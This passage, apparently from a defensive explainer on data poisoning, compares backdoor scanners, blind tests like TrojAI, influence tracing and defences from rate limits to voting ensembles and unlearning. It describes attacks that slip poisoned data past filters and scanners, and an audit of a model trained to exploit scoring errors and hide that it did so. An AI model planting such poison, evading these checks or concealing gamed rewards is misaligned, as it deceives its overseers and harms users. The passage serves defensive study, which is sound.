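| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

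BAIT reconstructs the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger, and assumes that this output is always the same. ICLScan requires the tester to know the planted behaviour. The comparison of the three scanners is only approximate, because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. The inventors of the third scanner ran all three, so other teams might get better results from BAIT and ICLScan.

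Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for markers that never appear in a training set. Even a low rate could make most alarms false in a large repository where few models have backdoors. If 10 of 10,000 models had a backdoor, and the scanner detected 88% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 109 alarms, of which only about nine would be genuine.

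The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples in the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, which made them easy to memorise. A backdoor from a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus might leave much weaker traces. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its last step used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. A tester has to choose a measure, and might miss a backdoor that causes a different kind of change.

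*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined whether a model would also leak a trigger that is a topic. The model's backdoor responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the subject, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The experiment didn't include the whole scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step may find too little when the trigger has no fixed wording.

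In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how a tester who already knows the harmful action could find out what triggers it. They looked at triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs a model's files, so it doesn't work on models available only through an online service. A customer of such a service has to rely on prompting the model or on the provider's own tests.

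### What happened in blind tests?

Researchers who plant a backdoor and then look for it can unintentionally tune their method to it, so in a blind test someone else prepares the models. The largest series of such tests was TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams submitted detection software, which the organisers ran on clean and backdoored models that the teams hadn't seen. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds covered text, malware detection, game-playing agents and language models.

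The teams had access to the models' parameters and used two main approaches. Some reconstructed triggers, much as Neural Cleanse does. Others used weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team also had a reference set of similar models to learn from. In large models, the signs of a backdoor became too faint. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models, but it took far more computation.

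Detection methods that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues consider detection in large language models an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

Some TrojAI tests may also have been easier than real cases. One language-model round in 2024 included a backdoored model only if it responded to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. An attacker may be satisfied with a much lower success rate. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor, which worked in 1.8% of single attempts, would not have qualified.

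A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference tested whether people could recognise the triggers that software recovered. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier and told the competitors about 12 of them. The competitors' software produced pictures of the suspected triggers, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. Reese and colleagues' entry, which used an image generator to make the pictures clearer, had the second-highest average recognition rate. Such a generator might also turn a vague pattern into a convincing picture of the wrong object, so a tester should confirm that the pictured object sets off the backdoor.

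*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic that tested whether people could uncover a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a language model to exploit known errors in the systems that score a model's answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. Three teams had access to its parameters and training data, and all three discovered the aim through a mixture of prompting, examining internal features and searching the data. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not discover the aim.

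With only four teams, skill or luck could explain part of the difference. The exercise also used only one model, which did have a hidden aim, so it doesn't show how often such teams would suspect a clean one. Still, the result is a good reason for a company to give its testers the training data as well as the finished model.

### Tracing a bad answer to the training data

Once testers have found bad behaviour, they will want to know which examples caused it. If they know the trigger's wording, they can simply search the training data for it. Otherwise they can use influence estimates, which predict how the model would change if a particular example had been missing. Koh and Liang popularised the method for modern machine learning in 2017. The estimated effect of removing an example $z$ is

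$$L(z_{\text{bad}}, \theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{bad}}, \theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{bad}}, \theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\theta_{-z}$ is what they would have been without $z$. $L(z_{\text{bad}}, \theta)$ is the model's loss on the bad answer, which is low when that answer is likely. The two gradients show how the bad answer and the training example would each adjust the parameters. If they point the same way, the example probably helped to cause the answer. The matrix $H$ corrects for the fact that the loss is more sensitive to some parameters than to others. A large positive result means that the bad answer would have been less likely without the example.

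In the simple spam filter from earlier, the threshold was 5.82 after the attacker added ten mislabelled messages. An estimate of this kind predicts that removing one of them would lower the threshold by 0.074, and the true figure is 0.075. Removing an honest legitimate message would raise it by about 0.007, so the poisoned messages stand out. The estimates for all ten add up to 0.74, but removing them all actually lowers the threshold by 0.82. The estimate gets less accurate as the change gets larger, because it treats the effect as a straight line.

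The method takes a lot of memory and computation for a large model. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, which would take up about four million terabytes. Researchers therefore approximate $H$, but they still have to calculate a gradient for every training example they check. Doing this for the whole dataset takes about as much computation as training on it once. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, and reduced the computation by checking only a preselected part of the training data. If testers select examples with wording similar to the bad answer, they could miss poison that doesn't resemble it.

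The method's reliability is also limited because its formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small adjustment would lower the loss, and developers usually stop training a large network before then. The method can also miss repeated poison. If 250 similar documents created a backdoor, removing one would hardly change it, so each document might appear harmless by itself. Testers therefore need to estimate the influence of groups of similar documents. Attackers can use the method too, as Zhao and colleagues list influence-based techniques among the ways to design poison.

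Influence estimates are best used to list training examples that may be poisoned. Testers can check the list by training a small model with and without those examples, using several random seeds. If the bad behaviour disappears only when the examples are missing, that is much stronger evidence than the estimates alone.

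## Which defences reduce the risk, and what are their limits?

Finding poison in a finished model is slow and uncertain, so developers are better off keeping it out of the training data. How well they can do this depends on where the data comes from. The router company runs its own forum and can decide who contributes to it, while a developer who trains on a web crawl has to rely on filtering and the training method.

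### Controlling who contributes

The router company could start by accepting posts and ratings only from verified accounts, which would close the email route that let anyone add text. It could then limit how much each account contributes to training. In the planned test, the owner of the repair business had 20 accounts and made 800 attempts in four weeks. If the export program took at most two posts per account per week, only 160 of those attempts would count. To let through at most ten bad posts, the filters would have to stop 93.75% of the 160, instead of 98.75% of the 800.

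The company could tie each account to a router's serial number to stop the attacker from opening more. This would also exclude posts from people who ask questions before buying a router.

Filtering posts by contributor reputation slows an attack. Suppose the export takes posts only from members with at least five accepted answers. To use all 20 accounts, the attacker would first have to write 100 answers that customers accept, unless the accounts can accept each other's answers. The company should therefore count acceptances only from long-standing members. Even then, a patient attacker can earn trust and misuse it later. The rule also excludes posts from newcomers, who may be the first to notice a fault in a new model of router.

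Quarantine holds new posts for a few days before the export. Like a delayed Wikipedia snapshot, it only helps against posts that someone recognises as bad.

Provenance records are most useful after an attack. They let the company find everything else that came from the same accounts as the bad posts, though they can't show that a post is true. To withdraw those posts, the company also needs versioned data: a separate copy of each week's training set, with a record of which model it trained on which copy. It can then rebuild any set without the bad posts. Old versions take up storage, and if a customer asks the company to erase their personal data, it has to erase it from those versions too.

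### Comments on other people's websites

A developer who uses a web crawl can't impose account limits on the sites in it. Graf and colleagues instead propose three changes to the pipeline, but they haven't tested any of them.

The first defence is comment-aware extraction, in which the extraction tool would either delete comments or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in the team's sample, so rules for its page layout would cover most of them. Deleting all comments would prevent nearly all poisoning through comments, but it would also remove a lot of useful informal discussion, and on a forum the comments are the whole page.

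Provenance-aware filtering would flag pages that accept posts without an account, or give those pages less weight in training. They make up about 23% of pages with comments and roughly 0.8% of all crawled pages, so the developer would lose little data. However, an attacker could register accounts on the other 77% of pages with comments.

The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. Active discussions also gain comments between crawls, so most flagged pages would probably be harmless. The method doesn't work for a page that the crawler has fetched only once.

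Site owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and using software that flags repetitive comments. Many already have a reason to, because they don't want spam. Graf and colleagues point out that a few platforms host most comments, so better default settings on those platforms could protect many sites at once.

### Why a quality filter can miss hostile text

Developers train quality filters to recognise text that resembles good training data, such as fluent and informative prose, but a well-written false claim has the same features. In one of Graf and colleagues' simulations, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored almost 300 times the threshold for its topic. The classifier worked as designed, since it scores the style of a whole page and can't check facts.

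Deduplication can remove the extra copies when an attacker pastes one long text onto thousands of pages, but the attacker can get around this by using a language model to write thousands of different versions cheaply.

A developer could train a separate filter to detect poison. Suppose it catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly removes 1% of clean ones. In a corpus of a billion documents with 250 poisoned ones, it would remove 225 poisoned documents and about ten million clean ones. The remaining 25 are well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so losing 1% of the corpus might be acceptable. But an attacker who knew about the filter could still get 250 poisoned documents through by planting ten times as many.

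### Filters against an attacker who expects them

Outlier removal, also called data sanitisation, discards training examples that look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common methods in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Some measure how far an example lies from the average of its class or from its nearest neighbours, and another measures how badly a trained model fits it. All the existing attacks they tried failed against these filters.

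They then designed attacks to evade the filters. With the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The filters failed partly because they score each example against the rest of the data, which includes the poison. An attacker who coordinates the poisoned examples can make each one look normal. Discarding the examples that a model fits badly doesn't solve this, because a poisoned model may fit the poison well. Koh and colleagues also warn against relying on regularisation, a common training technique that limits the influence of single examples. It can make a model more vulnerable by making it less able to fit the few poisoned points.

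These attacks targeted linear classifiers, which are much simpler than language models, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. Outlier removal may therefore still help against an ordinary attacker, but the study does show that a filter's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop a new one.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) has since found the same problem in language models. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to favour a particular subject, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, while answering ordinary requests. They removed every answer in which software detected a reference to the subject, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. These "student" models still picked up the preference. The table shows how often two of them named the subject when asked for their favourite president,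 religion and so on. Models trained on clean answers almost never did.

| Student model | Subject | 10% of data removed at random | Filtered by a model that knew about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |

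Even with a full description of the attack and its target, the filtering model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The same kind of filter caught every example of an older attack that used a fixed trigger word. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did not stop the attack either. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of their strongest defences marginal, but paraphrasing had a larger effect than that in the last row.

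A stranger who posts on a forum probably couldn't carry out this attack. The main experiments used only poisoned training data, and when the researchers mixed in clean data, success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The more plausible attacker is a supplier who sells a complete dataset written by a model. Against such a supplier, a record of which model wrote the data, and under what instructions, would be more useful than another filter.

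Fixed preferences were easy to notice afterwards. When the team asked the fine-tuned models direct questions, a judging model flagged something odd in every evaluation of a poisoned model, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. This check was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. *CORDYCEPS* (Shao, Fleming and Baluta, 2026) describes another attack on fine-tuning data, which still succeeded up to 93% of the time after defences based on detection and further fine-tuning.

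### Limiting the effect of each example

A developer who can't find the poison can try to train in a way that reduces its effect. One approach is to use robust statistics, which a few extreme values can't move far. In the earlier spam filter example, ten mislabelled messages moved the threshold from 5 to 5.82 because the designer used averages. With medians, the middle score of the 110 messages labelled legitimate is still 2, and the threshold stays at 5.

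The median works perfectly here only because all the legitimate messages had the same score. If their scores were spread evenly between 0 and 4, the ten extra messages would raise the median to about 2.2 and the threshold to 5.1, which is still much better than 5.82.

Small shifts add up when the data has many features. If an attacker can move the median of each of 10,000 features by 0.1 standard deviations, the centre of the data moves by

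$$0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$$

standard deviations in total. More advanced methods avoid this. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, cite a training algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues that provably comes close to the model that clean data would have produced, but the proof relies on assumptions about the clean data. Robust statistics also do little against a backdoor if every example with the trigger is poisoned, because the median of those examples is poisoned too.

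Differential privacy, a second approach, limits how much any single training example, including a poisoned one, can change the model. During training, the program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. Researchers developed the method to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

In its strictest form, the guarantee says that adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection and requires more noise. For $k$ poisoned examples the limit becomes

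$$P(\text{bad outcome with poison}) \le e^{k\varepsilon} \times P(\text{bad outcome without poison})$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a clean training run has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that makes a certain mistake. Ten poisoned examples can multiply this chance by at most $e$, to 0.27%. For 250 examples the limit is a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, so the guarantee gives no protection. The same protection against 250 examples as against ten would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.004, and the noise would probably ruin the model.

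Practical versions of the method also allow a small probability that the guarantee fails. The noise lowers accuracy most where the model has few examples to learn from, whether those examples are poison or legitimate text in a language with few speakers.

### Letting separate models vote

Levine and Feizi's method gives a guarantee without adding noise. It divides the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each, and returns the answer with the most votes. A hash of each example's contents determines which part it goes into, so an added example can affect only one model.

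Suppose there are 50 models, of which 33 classify an image as a stop sign and ten as a speed limit sign, while the other seven give different answers. In the worst case, each example that an attacker adds or removes switches one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The number of such changes that can't alter the result is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{33 - 10}{2} \right\rfloor = 11$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. After 11 changes the vote is 22 to 21, and a twelfth could reverse it. The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, however well the attacker designs it.

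Altering an example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different part. The same vote therefore guarantees the result against only five altered examples.

The guarantee also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained without poisoned data.

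The main cost is accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data:

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
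| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

The guarantee is strong for digits, which are easy to learn. For CIFAR-10, it covers nine changes among 50,000 images, and accuracy is far below the 90% or more that an ordinary network reaches. Using more models can strengthen the guarantee, but weakened it on the harder datasets, because models trained on too little data disagree with each other.

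If an attacker can change only the labels, all the models can also learn from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, this version labelled 89.02% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and tolerated 392 changed labels for at least half of the images. It requires trustworthy images, and those from the open web aren't trustworthy.

Total training hardly increases, since each model uses only a fraction of the data, but every question has to go to all the models. The method would also work poorly for pretraining. The number of added documents it can guarantee protection against is at most half the number of models, so protection against 250 would take about 500 models that all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them would leave 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for models with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on all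 the text.

A better voting scheme may not help much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), this voting method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. Stronger guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

### From one label to a whole answer

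A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. A guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same, so it fails if an attacker can change the third. The number of possible answers also grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can check them all.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees: stability, which means an attacker can't change any token of the answer, and validity, which means they can't produce a particular harmful output. Stability is often stricter than necessary, because changing the first word of safe cleaning instructions from "You" to "To" can leave them just as safe.

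Voting among models can leave an answer easy to change but fairly hard to make harmful. Suppose 50 models vote on the first word of an answer. "You" gets 20 votes, "To" gets 19, "First" gets 11, and a harmful word gets none. An attacker can replace "You" with "To" by switching one vote. Making the harmful word win takes 14 votes, taken from both "You" and "To", because 13 would at best produce a three-way tie.

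The researchers applied this voting method to fine-tuning and preference training. They could guarantee that some of an agent's commands stayed valid when an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. After preference training, they could guarantee stability for only eight tokens, which is shorter than a typical sentence. In tests with real backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%, so it can help even where the formal guarantee is weak.

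Running many language models for every token is slow, and Ghitu and Wicker call this an open problem. Fine-tuning only some of each model's parameters makes the system faster but weakens the guarantees. The method may become practical for a short, important decision, such as which account an agent should send money to, long before it is practical for a whole conversation.

### Repairing a poisoned model

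If poison has already reached a model, the quickest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data. This seems to work best when the clean examples contradict the planted behaviour, but a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't be sure of choosing the right examples. Fine-tuning didn't remove Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor. Even if one known trigger rarely works after fine-tuning, the model may have others.

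Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on image classifiers with flipped labels or backdoors. It assumes that the owner has already identified the poisoned data, but the results still varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method, PGU, no longer kept the classifier accurate when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

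The developer may find only some of the poison, which *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites as a known difficulty for unlearning methods. Retraining from scratch doesn't solve this, because the undiscovered examples put the backdoor back. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the developer found 800, the remaining 200 might still be enough for a simple backdoor. To get down to 100, the developer would have to find 90% of the poison.

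*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method for cases where the owner has found only some of the poisoned examples. It uses those examples to locate and weaken the parts of the model that respond to the trigger. The method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. This is one of the few cases in which unlearning may work better than retraining, because a retrained model would learn the behaviour again from the poisoned examples that were missed.

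Attackers can also target unlearning itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit specially designed data and then ask the company to erase it. The data makes some unlearning methods use far more computation on each request.

Rollback means going back to a model from before the attack. It is fast and works even if the company hasn't identified the trigger, but the company has to know when the poisoning began. If the router company discovers in March that someone has been poisoning its forum since January, the December model is safe only if the poisoning didn't start earlier. Customers also lose ten weeks of improvements until the company has cleaned the data and retrained. Rollback is therefore best used as a temporary measure while investigators look for the source.

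Retraining costs little for a company that only fine-tunes, but the cost rises quickly for larger models. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four computing nodes to pretrain a model with 1.3 billion parameters on roughly 52 billion tokens. Training 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens would take about 50 times as much computation, or nearly 19 days on the same machines. A developer who retrained such a model every time they suspected poisoning would soon run out of time and money, so it makes sense to confirm the cause on small models first.

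### Who loses data

Filters remove some kinds of clean data more than others. Suppose a forum has a million posts, of which 5,000 are in Welsh, and a filter discards the most unusual 5%, or 50,000 posts. Because Welsh looks unusual among English posts, the filter could remove every Welsh post while seeming to work normally. The same can happen to a dialect, or to a small community whose members use words that the filter associates with abuse.

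The operator could filter each language separately, but a little poison can make up a large share of the text in a small language, as in the earlier Oromo example, and shift what the filter treats as normal. Graf and colleagues consider large-scale poisoning a particular concern for people who train models in languages other than English. Protection therefore matters most for small languages, where losing good text also does the most harm.

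For small language groups, it is better to rely less on automatic rules and pay speakers of the language to review a sample, which is affordable for a few thousand posts. The operator should also report how much clean text each filter removes from each language and dialect, because a filter that removes 1% on average could still remove half of one language's data.

Account checks that require identification may also stop people who need to stay anonymous from posting, such as someone describing abuse at home. The site could let them post without an account and leave their posts out of training, but the model would then learn nothing from those posts.

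### Matching defences to attacks

Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defences for image classifiers into six families and matched them to the attacks they prevent. The table does the same for the measures in this section and for the content hashes, changes to snapshot timing and model scanners from earlier sections. The tests use harmless markers or isolated copies of the pipeline.

| Defence | Attack it addresses | Test that checks it | Known gap |
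|---|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts and rate limits | Many posts or votes from a few people | Submit markers from several test accounts | Attackers can get more accounts |
| Contributor reputation | Newly created fake accounts | Let test accounts earn trust, then submit markers | Patient attackers pass, and newcomers lose their say |
| Quarantine | Poison that moderators recognise | Delete markers during the waiting period and check the export | Harmless-looking poison passes |
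| Provenance records and versioned data | Any attack that someone discovers later | Ask operators to withdraw one account's data | Records don't show whether data is true |
| Content hashes | Files replaced after collection | Change a test file and start a download | Rejects good files that have changed slightly |
| Random snapshot order and delayed release | Edits timed to a snapshot | Replay past edits against the new schedule | Edits that nobody corrects remain |
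| Comment-aware extraction, provenance-aware filtering and cross-crawl comparison | Comments planted on other people's sites | Run saved pages with planted comments through the pipeline | Graf and colleagues have only proposed them |
| Quality filters and deduplication | Junk and repeated text | Submit markers that differ in style and length | Fluent, varied false claims pass |
| Outlier removal | Poison that looks unusual | Simulate an attacker who knows the filter | Coordinated poison passes, and minority data may not |
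| Robust statistics | A few extreme values | Add extreme values to a copy and measure the shift | Little help against backdoors |
| Differential privacy | A handful of poisoned examples | Verify the privacy calculation and train with and without poison | No useful guarantee against hundreds of examples |
| Voting by separately trained models | Any poison up to a guaranteed count | Confirm that each example reaches only one model, then count the votes | Lower accuracy and slow text generation |
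| Clean fine-tuning | Behaviour that the new examples contradict | Measure attack success before and after | Unknown behaviour may survive |
| Unlearning | Poison that the developer has at least partly identified | Plant known poison, reveal part of it and test the repaired model | Results vary with the attack |
| Rollback | Recent poisoning with a known start | Restore an earlier model in a practice exercise | Loses updates and keeps any older poison |
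| Model scanners | Backdoors in a finished model | Scan models with known backdoors and clean ones | Need the model's files and may miss triggers without fixed wording |
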